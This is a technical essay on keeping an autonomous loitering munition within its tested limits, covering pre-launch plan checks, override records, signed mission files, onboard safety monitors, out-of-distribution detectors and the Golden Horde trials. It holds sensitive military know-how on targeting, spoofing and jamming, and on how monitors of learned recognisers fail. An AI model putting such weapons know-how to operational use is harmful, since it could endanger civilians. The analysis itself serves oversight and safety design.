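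This is the closest precedent for a plan check that can block a launch, but sending the request to the owner of the restriction would work badly for the snow mission. The liaison officers can find out whether an aircraft is in the corridor, so their answer is enough to decide the request. The owner of a limit on the recogniser is presumably the test organisation, and its testers know only that nobody has tested the recogniser in snow at dusk. They can report the nearest results, but someone else has to decide whether to take the risk.

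Gun no-fire sectors are a precedent for refusals that no one can override. On a warship, a cut-out stops a gun from firing while its barrel points at the ship's own superstructure. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) similarly requires designers to prevent armed unmanned vehicles from firing into their own structure or other weapons. An override would be useless here because designers know exactly where the superstructure is, a shot into it is certain to do harm, and no tactical situation justifies one.

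Some breaches of a mission plan resemble the gun sector and others resemble the air corridor. Sorting them by the likely harm, the strength of the evidence and the ease of fixing the plan suggests something like this:

| Breach | Suggested response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope file does not match the recogniser or camera | Refusal without override | The crew can load the right file |
| Senior officials have not approved this use of the weapon | Refusal; only those officials can lift it | More tests would not supply the approval |
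| Recogniser took civilian vehicles for targets in these conditions | Refusal; override by a senior commander with legal advice | The danger is known |
| Untested conditions, civilians possibly nearby | Second person's approval | The danger is unknown and could be severe |
| Untested conditions, no civilians within reach | Typed acknowledgement | A mistake mostly wastes a munition |
| Recogniser misses many targets in these conditions | Advisory warning | The planner can judge the odds |

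The fourth and fifth rows depend on knowing who is in the valley, which the plan alone does not show. If the planner has no recent information about civilians, the software should use the fourth row.

### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed software that makes people accept responsibility before they send out an armed robot. They were partly answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that somebody must be responsible for a possible war crime, but that it would be unjust to hold the officer who ordered a fully autonomous robot into action responsible. Arkin and colleagues think this problem can be solved if everyone who deploys the robot first accepts a clearly stated share of responsibility.

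Their prototype, the "responsibility advisor", works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server verifies them.
2. The operator selects a mission from a library that a commander has already screened.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language. The operator ticks a box for each and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws of war that apply.
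4. The software does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

An "obligation" here is a rule that authorises lethal force in this mission. Its explanation must make clear why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies a legitimate target and how it keeps its response proportionate to the threat. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the "ethical governor", which applies them during the mission.

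Overriding the rules to let the robot fire is deliberately awkward. Two people have to enter codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator sees an explanation of every rule the shot would break and has to tick each one separately, and only the ticked rules are lifted. The software then reports the override to higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities. Stopping the robot from firing requires only one person and no explanation.

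Arkin and colleagues adapted their two-person rule from the 2007 safety guide, which requires two independent, validated messages in the right order before a weapon fires. The Department of Defense allowed the same operator to send both messages by separate actions, which protects against accidental firing. Requiring a superior to enter a code also protects against bad judgement, at least if the superior reads the plan first.

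They write that it may be wise to leave the override out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. But the rules they had in mind were the laws of war, which they would let humans override only in an imminent catastrophe, if at all. Launching into snow that the weapon was not tested in may be lawful, so humans can be allowed to override a rule against it in less extreme circumstances.

Planning software should not copy one detail of the design's logic table, in which an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses the override to cancel a permission to fire, and the governor then withdraws the permission too. If the override is still on, it reverses the withdrawal, and the robot can fire again. An override should instead apply to one named limit and lift only that limit, so that it cannot end up doing the opposite of what the operator intended.

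The evidence that the advisor works is slight. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and tried two missions based on real events. In the first, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the advisor correctly warned that the robot must not fire on targets near cultural property. In the second, based on a video of a helicopter crew killing a wounded man, it displayed the obligations towards prisoners. These trials show that the software displays the right text. Arkin and colleagues were still testing whether people who read it follow the law more closely, and experience with warnings elsewhere suggests that some users would tick the boxes without reading.

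For the snow mission, the larger gap is that none of the five steps compares the plan with the recogniser's tests. The operator could read every obligation carefully, type their name and launch into untested conditions without knowing it. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include knowing the situation and reasonably foreseeing the consequences. A signature from someone who can do neither lets investigators identify whom to blame, but it does not answer Sparrow's objection. A simple remedy would be for the software to add the plan check's result to the list of things the operator has to accept, including the fact that nobody knows the error rate.

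### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which people set out which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. People with the necessary authority would decide beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what the system may do in situations where no human could follow events closely enough.

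Before signing, they would have to work with the system extensively in simulations, exercises and trials, until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Devitt suggests changing the speed of the simulations to suit human attention. Simulations of fast systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, would be slowed down enough for people to follow each decision. Those of slow systems, such as underwater drones on long patrols, would be sped up, because people stop paying attention when nothing happens. A two-hour search over a valley would suit the faster speed, since a commander could watch 20 of them in an afternoon, with lorries on the road in some and armour in others.

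A directive for planning software could settle some overrides in advance. In December, the brigade commander, a lawyer and a tester might agree that the munition may search in snow after sunset if a reconnaissance drone has found the road empty within the past 30 minutes, the search lasts no longer than 20 minutes, and the date is before 31 March. When a planner submits such a plan in February, the software checks these conditions and, if they are met, releases the file with the directive attached. Nobody has to wait for an appeal or reason about recognisers with four minutes left. This avoids much of the harm that delay would cause, as long as the group foresaw the situation.

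The medical comparison is imperfect because patients who sign a directive accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts them for lorry drivers who have no say. Doctors can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, but nobody can do this for a munition without a data link. A directive for a weapon therefore has to be narrower than a medical one, and the software should return to its normal refusal whenever a condition is missing or unclear.

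Devitt leaves the legal requirements, prohibitions and operational limits in a directive to be set for each deployment. A directive also provides no new evidence about the recogniser. If the tester at the December meeting has no results for snow after sunset, the group still has to guess, although it does so earlier and with time for discussion.

### What an override record contains

Every override needs a record, because without one it is just a way around the refusal. The record has to let an investigator reconstruct what people knew when they decided, and help testers choose what to test next.

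| Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| The plan, and the versions of the recogniser, camera and envelope file | Software |
| Each limit broken, the planned value and the nearest test results | Software |
| Whether the recogniser failed in these conditions or nobody tested it | Software |
| What the unit knew about civilians in the area, and how recently | Planner |
| The reason for going ahead, and the alternatives considered | Planner |
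| Who asked, who approved, and when | Software |
| When the override expires | Approver |
| The outcome, with "unknown" as a separate answer from "no harm" | Unit, after the mission |

People in a hurry will enter anything a field accepts, so the software should fill in everything it can and leave the planner only the two or three questions that matter. Each override should apply to one plan and one launch window, with an expiry time so that a single approval can't cover a whole winter. The override also has to be in the mission file, or an onboard check might end the search at the limit the commander lifted.

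The last row needs an explicit "unknown" because a reader could mistake a blank for a success. The software should also keep the refusals that nobody appealed, since they are the only record of the missions the army gave up.

A copy of each override record should go to someone outside the unit, since a commander who approves a launch is a poor judge of whether it was justified. Sending it to military lawyers at a higher headquarters seems realistic. Few armies would accept the proposal by Arkin and colleagues to send details of an operation to international authorities while it is still going on. The records also have to last, and they could follow the rule in the Department of Defense's safety standard, which requires the government to keep the documents behind every formal acceptance of risk for the life of the system.

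### Who may change the limits

Changing the envelope file should require different people and better evidence than an override does, because the change moves a limit for everybody, while an override lifts it for one mission.

The maker knows the recogniser best and will often be the first to hear of a fault, but it also wants to sell a weapon with few restrictions. Under NSPM-11, it also cannot have the final say over American systems. Its natural role is to propose changes and provide supporting data.

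Testers should decide whether a combination counts as validated, because that is a question about evidence. They should not decide which risks are worth taking, because they would tend to refuse too much, since they get blamed for a wrong attack and hardly ever for a lost bridge.

Commanders have the opposite bias. They know what the mission is worth and answer for their own troops, so they should be able to grant a single override but not add to the file of validated conditions. If a commander could add snow at dusk to the file, no one would need an override for it again, and the next brigade would assume the weapon had been tested in those conditions. The safety standard requires the users' representative to agree to serious risks, which suggests a reasonable division of responsibility. Testers certify the evidence, a senior official accepts the risk for the whole force, and the commanders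 who will use the weapon have to concur.

Tightening a limit can be quicker than loosening one. A single operator can stop Arkin's robot, for example. If a unit finds that the munition dives at snowploughs, its commander should be able to ban the unit from using it on cleared roads that same day. A ban for the whole force can wait a little longer for an official to decide, since it might leave another brigade without its only weapon. Arkin and colleagues add that those who write a rule, and those who translate it into a form the machine can use, carry responsibility of their own. Every entry in the envelope file should therefore list the people who approved and encoded it.

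Repeated overrides of the same limit cannot replace tests. Even if a commander knows for certain that ten missions in snow at dusk all went well, those missions are no stronger evidence than ten error-free trials.

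## Keeping the limits in force after launch

The repaired valley plan was within the limits as long as the crew confirmed 5 km of visibility and the munition searched between 16:30 and 17:05. Even if the crew confirms the visibility, fog can fill the valley during the half-hour flight. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) lists fog among the most frequent adverse conditions for drone images and notes that it makes detection less accurate. A headwind can also delay the arrival, the munition's position estimate can drift, and the armoured vehicles can drive into the village. The weapon therefore has to store the limits and keep checking its measurements against them. For the invented munition, this could work as follows.

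### From the planning software to the weapon

The mission file carries the limits to the munition, together with the route and the target classes. For the valley, the file contains the 21 km² search area that excludes the village, the latest time for an attack, the minimum height of the sun, the minimum visibility and the permitted downward angles. It also specifies how the munition responds to a breach of each limit, and it records any override.

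A digital signature reveals whether anyone has altered the file between planning and loading, by accident or on purpose. The planning software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every character in the file, and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The munition holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If someone has changed the end of the search from 17:05 to 17:50, the hash no longer matches the signature, and the munition will not arm.

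The signature also stops planners from using an older program to skip the plan check. The munition will reject files from programs other than the checking software, as long as the army guards the signing key and only that software can use it. The software must sign a file only after the plan passes or someone with authority overrides the refusal.

A valid signature does not show that the limits are right, or that the file is for today's mission. Yesterday's file for the same valley also has a valid signature, so the file needs to include a launch window and the munition's serial number. If a delay takes the launch past the window, the crew has to run the plan check again and load a new file.

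The munition then checks its own software. The plan check relied on the versions listed in the unit's records, but a technician may have updated the recogniser since. The munition can compute hashes of its installed programs and compare them with the values in the mission file. This is safer than comparing version numbers, which may match even when an installation failed halfway.

### Measuring the limits in flight

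The time limit should be a clock time instead of a duration. If the file allowed 35 minutes of searching and the munition arrived 20 minutes late, it would search until 17:25, when the sun is only about 6.5 degrees high. With a clock limit, it would stop at 17:05. The munition also has to keep enough fuel to reach the planner's chosen end point. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar check for cars, testing whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

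The area limit depends on how accurately the munition can determine its position. Without satellite navigation, it has to estimate its position by adding up its measured movements, and small errors accumulate. If the possible error grows by 10 metres a minute, it reaches 650 metres after a 30-minute approach and a 35-minute search. To be sure of staying inside the approved area, the munition has to keep that far from the edges, which reduces the usable part of a 21 km² square to about 11 km².

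The target may also move during the dive. A dive from 1,000 metres away at 180 km/h takes 20 seconds, in which an armoured vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers 200 metres. The munition should therefore withhold its attack if the vehicle is in the village or closer to it than 200 metres plus the possible position error.

The munition can calculate the height of the sun from its clock and position. A light sensor would also register thick cloud, but that helps only if the testers recorded brightness during the trials.

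Visibility is harder to measure from the air. Haze weakens the contrast between an object and its background. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share remaining at distance *d* is

0.05^(d/V)

At 1,200 metres, the longest range in the envelope file, an object keeps 49% of its contrast when visibility is 5 km and 17% when it is 2 km. The munition can check visibility without data on how dark a particular rock really is by photographing the same rock from 1,200 and 600 metres. When visibility is 5 km, the contrast in the picture from 1,200 metres is 70% of the contrast in the picture from 600 metres. A lower percentage means that visibility is below the 5 km limit. The method assumes even haze and steady light, and an infrared camera would need its own version.

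### When the munition breaks a limit

The American directive's duty to stop or ask leaves open how a weapon should do either. Four responses cover most cases.

| Response | Valley example | Radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the attack and keep searching | Fog covers one end of the valley | Not needed |
| Ask an operator | Two visibility measurements disagree | Needed in both directions |
| Divert to another area | Fog fills the whole valley | Needed unless the planner approved the second area before launch |
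| End the mission | The sun drops below 10 degrees | Not needed |

Holding the attack is suitable when the conditions may be temporary, and the only drawback is delay. Asking an operator makes sense only if the operator can get information that the munition can't. If no answer arrives by a set deadline, the munition should treat the silence as a refusal.

A second search area needs its own plan check for the time the munition would arrive. A munition that leaves the valley at 16:50 for another valley 45 km away arrives at 17:05, just as the light drops below the limit there too.

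To end the mission, the munition flies to a spot that the planner chose because it is empty. If the munition can no longer determine its position, it cannot find that spot, so it should disarm the warhead before it comes down. The last check has to come before the munition is too far into a dive to pull out, because none of these responses helps after that.

### Jamming and false navigation signals

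Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and a receiver can usually detect the loss. The munition can then rely on its own motion sensors and allow for a growing position error. A false navigation signal is more dangerous because the receiver still reports a position, but the position is wrong. The area check would then pass even with the munition over the village. To catch this, the munition can compare the satellite position with its motion sensors and with landmarks. If the results differ by more than normal drift can explain, it should treat its position as unknown and hold off the attack.

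Satellite signals also carry the time, and a false signal could set the munition's clock back and extend the search past sunset. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in two hours, so the munition can keep the time the crew set at loading and ignore a satellite time that conflicts with it.

An enemy can also exploit these safe responses. If every loss of signal ended the mission, one jammer could protect a whole valley. Losing the data link need not count as a breach if the munition can still check that it is within its limits and the plan does not require an operator. But a munition that loses its position has to treat that as a breach, because it can no longer determine whether it is over the valley or the village.

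### A simple monitor with the last word

Most of these checks are short calculations using time, position and light. A small program that testers can fully verify, like the deterministic checkpoint in the Department of Defense's guide to unmanned systems, could run the checks and overrule the recogniser. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting a learned component's authority to situations where the assumptions behind the component's safety still hold.

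The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but not fully trusted controller, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the system nears an unsafe state. *GURU* (2026) traces the design from a 2001 paper by Sha to later work on flight control and spacecraft. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built it for a pendulum that has to stay upright and for a small rover. They ran the neural networks and the safety functions on the same chip but in isolated compartments, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the neural networks would not spread to the safety functions. The monitor could limit the rover's speed, position and distance from obstacles. In their experiments, the simple controller prevented failures that the neural networks would have caused.

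The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. A pendulum that has tipped too far will fall whichever controller takes over, and a munition close to impact can no longer avoid hitting something.

A munition's fallback is simple, since the munition only has to stop attacking and keep flying, but monitoring is harder. A rover can measure its distance to a wall with a separate sensor, but no simple instrument can measure whether a vehicle is a tank. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that tasks such as computer vision have no straightforward alternative to neural networks that a monitor could use to check the answer. The munition's monitor can check whether the sun is high enough for the recogniser's test results to apply, but not whether the recogniser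 has identified a particular vehicle correctly.

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan designed an early monitor for weapons at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their "ethical governor" sits between the software that decides what an armed robot does and the hardware that does it. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and other information into logical statements, such as that the target is near a cultural landmark.
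2. It checks these statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the shot.
3. It looks for an obligation to use force. If it finds none, it also blocks the shot.
4. It starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the firing position that does the least collateral damage. If the damage is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the shot if none is acceptable.

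After the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the broken rule so that the robot or its commander can replan. The three researchers also let a robot that is uncertain of a target's identity try to identify it better before proposing an attack again. They built a prototype in a robot simulator.

The weak point is the first step, in which the governor accepts a target if the recogniser's certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission. Its designers explicitly assumed that accurate identification, with a usable measure of certainty, would eventually be possible. The lorry in the snow example would pass any practical threshold. An envelope file could help by adding a prohibition that the governor can apply without relying on the recogniser, such as no attacks when the sun is below 10 degrees.

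### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

The envelope file covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, so it may omit a new paint scheme or a dirty lens. Researchers have therefore built detectors that flag pictures unlike the training data. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these detectors do not work well enough for a munition to identify on its own when its recogniser is unreliable. If they did, armies might need far fewer tests.

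Many detectors flag a picture when the recogniser's confidence in its answer is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried this with 14 image classifiers. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A network can give a high confidence score to a picture unlike those it was trained on, as happened with the lorry in the snow.

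Other detectors measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures in the network's internal representation. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested such detectors on radar recognisers for the US Navy and the Air Force's munitions directorate. They trained 50 networks on simulated pictures of military vehicles with heavy artificial noise. The ranges below cover the four networks they examined closely.

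| Test pictures | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from about 30° above the horizon | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the noise-free simulated pictures than of the real ones from similar angles, yet the networks classified the simulated ones better. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged pictures was also the most accurate. The flags were somewhat informative, since all four networks did worse on flagged real pictures from similar angles than on unflagged ones. But one network misclassified 24% of the real pictures that the detector accepted. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection cannot replace measuring performance.

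Even several monitors combined can miss many errors and raise many false alarms. Dario and colleagues tested three on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended operating conditions. Another flagged pictures with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. The third looked for unusual signals inside the network. Under a strict standard for locating the runway, the network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated pictures. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors but also raised false alarms on 31.1% of all the pictures.

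They therefore accepted 59.2% of the pictures. Accepted errors made up 10.5% of all pictures, so the error rate among accepted pictures was 10.5/59.2, or 17.7%, hardly better than the 20.2% without monitors. The monitor of internal signals alone had an error rate of 18.1% and rejected only about a tenth of the pictures. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

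In heavy artificial fog, the monitor of brightness and similar properties caught nearly all the network's errors, but only by rejecting 95% of the pictures, most of which the network had handled correctly. With moderate frosted blur, it missed about five errors in six. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European aviation regulator also wants developers to monitor how a network internally represents the situation, but there are no established methods for doing this yet.

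Dusk is a particular problem for detectors of degraded pictures. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, scored by how often it ranked a degraded picture as worse than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On drone pictures with artificial damage, it scored 84% at the mildest level and 97% at the most severe. It did worse in real weather, scoring 69% for heavy snow and 77% for dense fog in one collection, or 72% and 82% after training with artificial weather. On ordinary photographs that were artificially darkened, it scored about 50% at the first four levels and 98% at the fifth. A detector like this could miss most of a sunset, which software could track exactly using a clock and the formula for the sun's height.

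False alarms also limit what a munition can do with such a detector. Suppose the detector checks one picture a second and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. It would raise about 105 false alarms in a 35-minute search, so a munition that ended its mission at the first flag would seldom last a minute. It is better to let a flag block only an attack on the object in that picture.

Even a useful detector would not make an untested mission as safe as a tested one. In the original valley plan, the assumed rate of false targets outside the limits gave a 38% chance of at least one false target. If a detector blocked half of them, the chance would fall to 21%, still far above the 4.7% inside the limits. Confirming that it blocked half would also require pictures of lorries in snow at dusk, and an army with enough of those could test the recogniser on them directly and add the result to the envelope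 file. A detector should therefore be able to veto attacks within the limits but never authorise any outside them.

### The Golden Horde trials

In its Golden Horde programme, the US Air Force tested weapons that followed preloaded rules. Engineers fitted gliding Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a seeker that homes on GPS jammers, and a processor that let the bombs coordinate. *GOLDEN HORDE COLOSSEUM*, an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet, explains that rules of engagement loaded before launch specified what the bombs could and could not do, and what should happen if they found no acceptable option. The bombs also carried a "playbook" of approved group behaviours, each allowed only under set conditions. The laboratory classed the bombs as semi-autonomous.

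On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. They made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. AFRL reported that they applied the rules a mission planner had loaded, ranked the jammer below other targets and jointly selected the two with the highest priority. But an "improper weapon software load" prevented the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so both bombs flew to a fail-safe location.

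AFRL's investigator was "very pleased" with the test, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bombs had failed to hit the right target. Both descriptions are fair, because the coordination software made its choice and the commands to carry it out went missing, but the bombs still came down at a place that people had picked in advance. That fallback worked because it did not depend on the missing commands. A loitering munition's safe response should likewise not depend on its recogniser.

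Comparing the installed software with an approved list might have stopped the release, although AFRL did not explain what was improper about the load. The rules were apparently sound, so a plan check would have found nothing wrong. Inside Defense reported the following month that the laboratory was fixing its software processes.

Before the test on 19 February 2021, the team corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware (AFRL, 2021). Four bombs then identified a target that appeared during the flight, followed their rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times. In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs at White Sands in New Mexico. A ground station radioed the bombs a new high-priority target, and two of them hit a single location in a coordinated attack (AFRL, 2021).

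The May test also shows how a radio link could bypass a plan check. A target sent to the weapon in flight was not in the plan, so nobody has compared it with the validated conditions. The ground station would have to run the check before sending the target, and the weapon would have to verify the sender's signature and apply its onboard limits to the new target. AFRL's accounts do not mention such a check.

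The trials provide little evidence about limits on light or weather, because the seeker searched for radio signals and the laboratory reported no test in which a bomb had to give up an attack because conditions changed. By the same 95% rule that applies to recogniser tests, the two successes after the software fix are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

The Air Force cancelled further flights with a decoy missile and moved the work to a simulation environment called the Colosseum. It decided not to buy the modified bombs, but General Arnold Bunch, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, told Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that the results would inform other weapons. In 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Golden Horde was closing and that its lessons would go to the Colosseum and to a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters.

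## Testing and updating the enforcement software

The failed Golden Horde test used a faulty software load, though its rules were apparently sound. A plan check can fail in a similar way. Most plan-check failures look like an ordinary pass, so staff have to watch for indirect signs of failure.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit in the envelope file | An analyst types 1° instead of 10° for the minimum height of the sun | The file differs from the test report, or errors cluster in conditions that pass |
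| Outdated target-class library | The enemy fields a tank variant that the library lacks | Munitions fly over known targets without attacking |
| Bad map or weather data | The map is older than the village | Recent pictures or crews' measurements differ from the data |
| Unit or coordinate error | The planner enters feet and the software expects metres | The distance or area does not match the order |
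| Permissive default | The forecast fails to load, and the software fills in 10 km of visibility | Many plans contain exactly the same value |
| Planner describes the conditions so that the plan passes | "Snow" becomes "grass" after a refusal | The same plan comes back minutes later with one field changed |
| Staff treat a pass as proof that the attack is lawful | The space for legal advice contains only "plan check passed" | Nobody has recorded who is near the target |

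Small errors in units, coordinate formats or time zones can defeat a limit. At an altitude of 500 metres, the sensor looks down at 30 degrees on a vehicle 1,000 metres away. If the munition reads the 500 as feet, it flies at 152 metres and the angle is about 9 degrees, far outside the tested 25 to 35. Coordinates of 45.30 degrees and 45 degrees 30 minutes are 22 km apart, so confusing them could make the software check the wrong valley. A one-hour time zone error could let a search that should end at 17:05 run until 18:05, when the sun is just below the horizon. Planners could catch all three errors if the software showed them a map, the distance from the launch site and the local time of sunset, and they checked this information.

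A single changed field proves little, because planners also correct honest mistakes. Patterns across many plans are better evidence. If forecasts for a region range from 3 to 8 km of visibility, but a third of one unit's plans list exactly 5 km, somebody is probably choosing the number to fit the limit.

The last failure in the table is a misunderstanding, so better data will not fix it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) describes target selection as a multi-stage process that narrows a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. The plan check covers one technical condition in that process and does not change the legal duty to verify targets. A message such as "Within tested conditions; legality not assessed" would mislead fewer people than a green tick.

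An enemy could also cause some of these failures on purpose. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons lists cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. If an intruder changes a limit before the army signs the envelope file, the signature will still be valid. Comparing the signed file with an offline copy of the test report would reveal the change.

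### The acceptance test

The weapon's test programme may not cover the planning software. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for instance, excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. An army can require a separate acceptance test for the software in the contract.

Most of the mission plans used to test the software should be ones it must refuse, because confirming what it won't do matters more for a plan check than establishing what it can do. The American defence research organisation IDA observed in a briefing that military testing has usually had the opposite emphasis (IDA, 2019).

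The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests that stress a system at least to the limits of its expected use, and sometimes beyond its normal operating limits. For a plan check, this means a pair of plans for every limit, one just inside and one just outside. For the munition's entry on open, snow-covered ground, they could look like this:

| Limit | Should pass | Should fail |
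|---|---|---|
| Light | Search ends at 17:05 | Search ends at 17:06 |
| Visibility | 5.0 km | 4.9 km |
| Downward angle | 25° | 24° |
| Range | 1,200 m | 1,210 m |
| Terrain | Area stops at the village margin | Area extends 10 m into the margin |
| Target class | The three tested variants | Those three and an untested one |
| Recogniser | The version in the envelope file | The next version |

Each plan in the right-hand column should break only one limit. If a plan breaks two, the software may refuse it because of the first, and testers won't notice if the check for the second is missing. Testers also need plans that combine permitted values in untested ways, such as snow at dusk.

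These checks are simple arithmetic, so the software should get every plan right if its data is correct. A score of 95% would mean that it has a bug.

Next, testers feed the software bad files. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), its test manual for AI-enabled systems, defines negative testing, which uses deliberately invalid inputs, and fuzz testing, which generates random and unexpected ones. Testers could cut the envelope file off halfway, remove the terrain map or supply last week's forecast. They could write a visibility of 4.5 km as "4,5", which a program that ignores commas would read as 45 km. Each time, the software should report the fault and produce no mission file. Crashing is safer than accepting a bad file, but anyone who can crash the software can keep the weapon from being used.

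The manual also lists differential testing, which compares programs that do the same job. A second team could write its own plan check from the same specification and run 100,000 random plans through both programs. Any disagreement would reveal a fault in at least one of them. Both programs would use the same envelope file, so this test could miss errors in the file. A separate analyst should therefore rebuild a sample of its entries from the original test report.

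The last part of the test needs real planners. The US Department of Defense's test policy, *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), calls for actual operators to work through scenarios from start to finish in a controlled environment. Planners from ordinary units might get 12 minutes per plan, with radio calls interrupting them and an officer repeatedly asking when the munition will launch. Most plans would contain a breach that the planners could repair. One would be within the limits but have a crowded market in the search area, to show how many planners treat a pass as permission to attack. For another, testers would secretly switch off the light check, so that the software passes a search after dark. This would test whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions when it leaves its expected performance envelope, a question raised in the manual. Observers should also count how often planners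 change the description of the ground instead of changing the plan.

### Measuring the errors

Once units use the software with real maps and forecasts, it will make mistakes that the laboratory test could not show. Assume for now that the munition performs acceptably in every plan inside the limits and in none outside. The two error rates are then:

false-refusal rate = refused plans inside the limits ÷ all plans inside the limits

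missed-breach rate = accepted plans outside the limits ÷ all plans outside the limits

Suppose planners submit 1,000 plans, of which 100 break a limit. The software refuses 95 of these and wrongly refuses 45 of the other 900.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a limit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within the limits | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The software wrongly refuses 5% of good plans and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones, yet 45 of its 140 refusals, or 32%, are false because there are nine times as many good plans as bad ones. The 32% is the error rate planners see when the software refuses a plan. The software's overall accuracy of 95%, which a maker would rather advertise, is a poor guide because accepting every plan would give an accuracy of 90%.

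The share of refusals that are false can also change while the software stays the same. If planners learn the limits and only 20 plans in 1,000 break one, the same error rates give 19 correct refusals and 49 false ones. Now 72% of refusals are false, and planners may conclude that the software has got worse, although the share rose because fewer of their plans break a limit.

Adding a safety margin reduces missed breaches but increases false refusals. If the software required a forecast of 6 km of visibility instead of 5, it might catch 98 of the 100 breaches but wrongly refuse 90 good plans. That would be 15 more false refusals for each additional breach caught.

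Missed breaches are harder to find than false refusals because nobody complains when a plan is accepted. An auditor who rechecked a random 100 of the 860 accepted plans, using better maps and the actual weather, would have only a 46% chance of finding at least one of the five missed breaches.

The assumption about the munition's performance is also too simple. If the recogniser would have worked in 40 of the 95 plans that the software correctly found outside the limits, those refusals were false too, and the share of false refusals rises to 85 of 140, or 61%. Finding out how often the recogniser would have worked requires flying it in the refused conditions, because no test of the planning software can measure this.

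### Changes within weeks

Even an accurate envelope file becomes outdated when the enemy adapts. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the weapons' sensors no longer recognised the tanks. It concludes that forces should be able to update autonomous weapons quickly, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months".

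In Ukraine, a platoon commander can send a manufacturer a 15-second video of a failure and, in ideal conditions, get a patch or a hardware change within days (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, 2026). The fastest firms send software updates over the air and have engineers in direct contact with frontline units. Slower firms lock production batches for months and update their firmware on their own schedule.

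Other estimates are longer. Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War* cites the analyst Samuel Bendett, who found that both sides developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The Cipher Brief cites reports that jam-resistant antennas on Russian drones get new software every few months. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, the American acquisition route for software requires a release at least once a year, although security fixes can come sooner. None of these figures measures how long a recogniser stays accurate against changing camouflage, but such rapid changes make it risky to rely on a year-old test.

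A plan check handles changes to the recogniser and changes to its targets badly. When the army retrains the recogniser, the new version does not match the envelope file, so the software rejects every plan, even if the new version is better. Plans still pass after the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, because the recogniser version matches the file even though the tests no longer represent the targets.

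### Full retests, provisional limits and field data

The safest response to a new recogniser is to repeat all the tests before anyone uses it. If that takes eight weeks and a new version arrives every three, developers will have released two more versions by the time testers finish one. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) identifies the same problem and adds that even small changes to the data or training can alter a model's behaviour significantly. Testers therefore cannot assume that old results still apply after a minor update.

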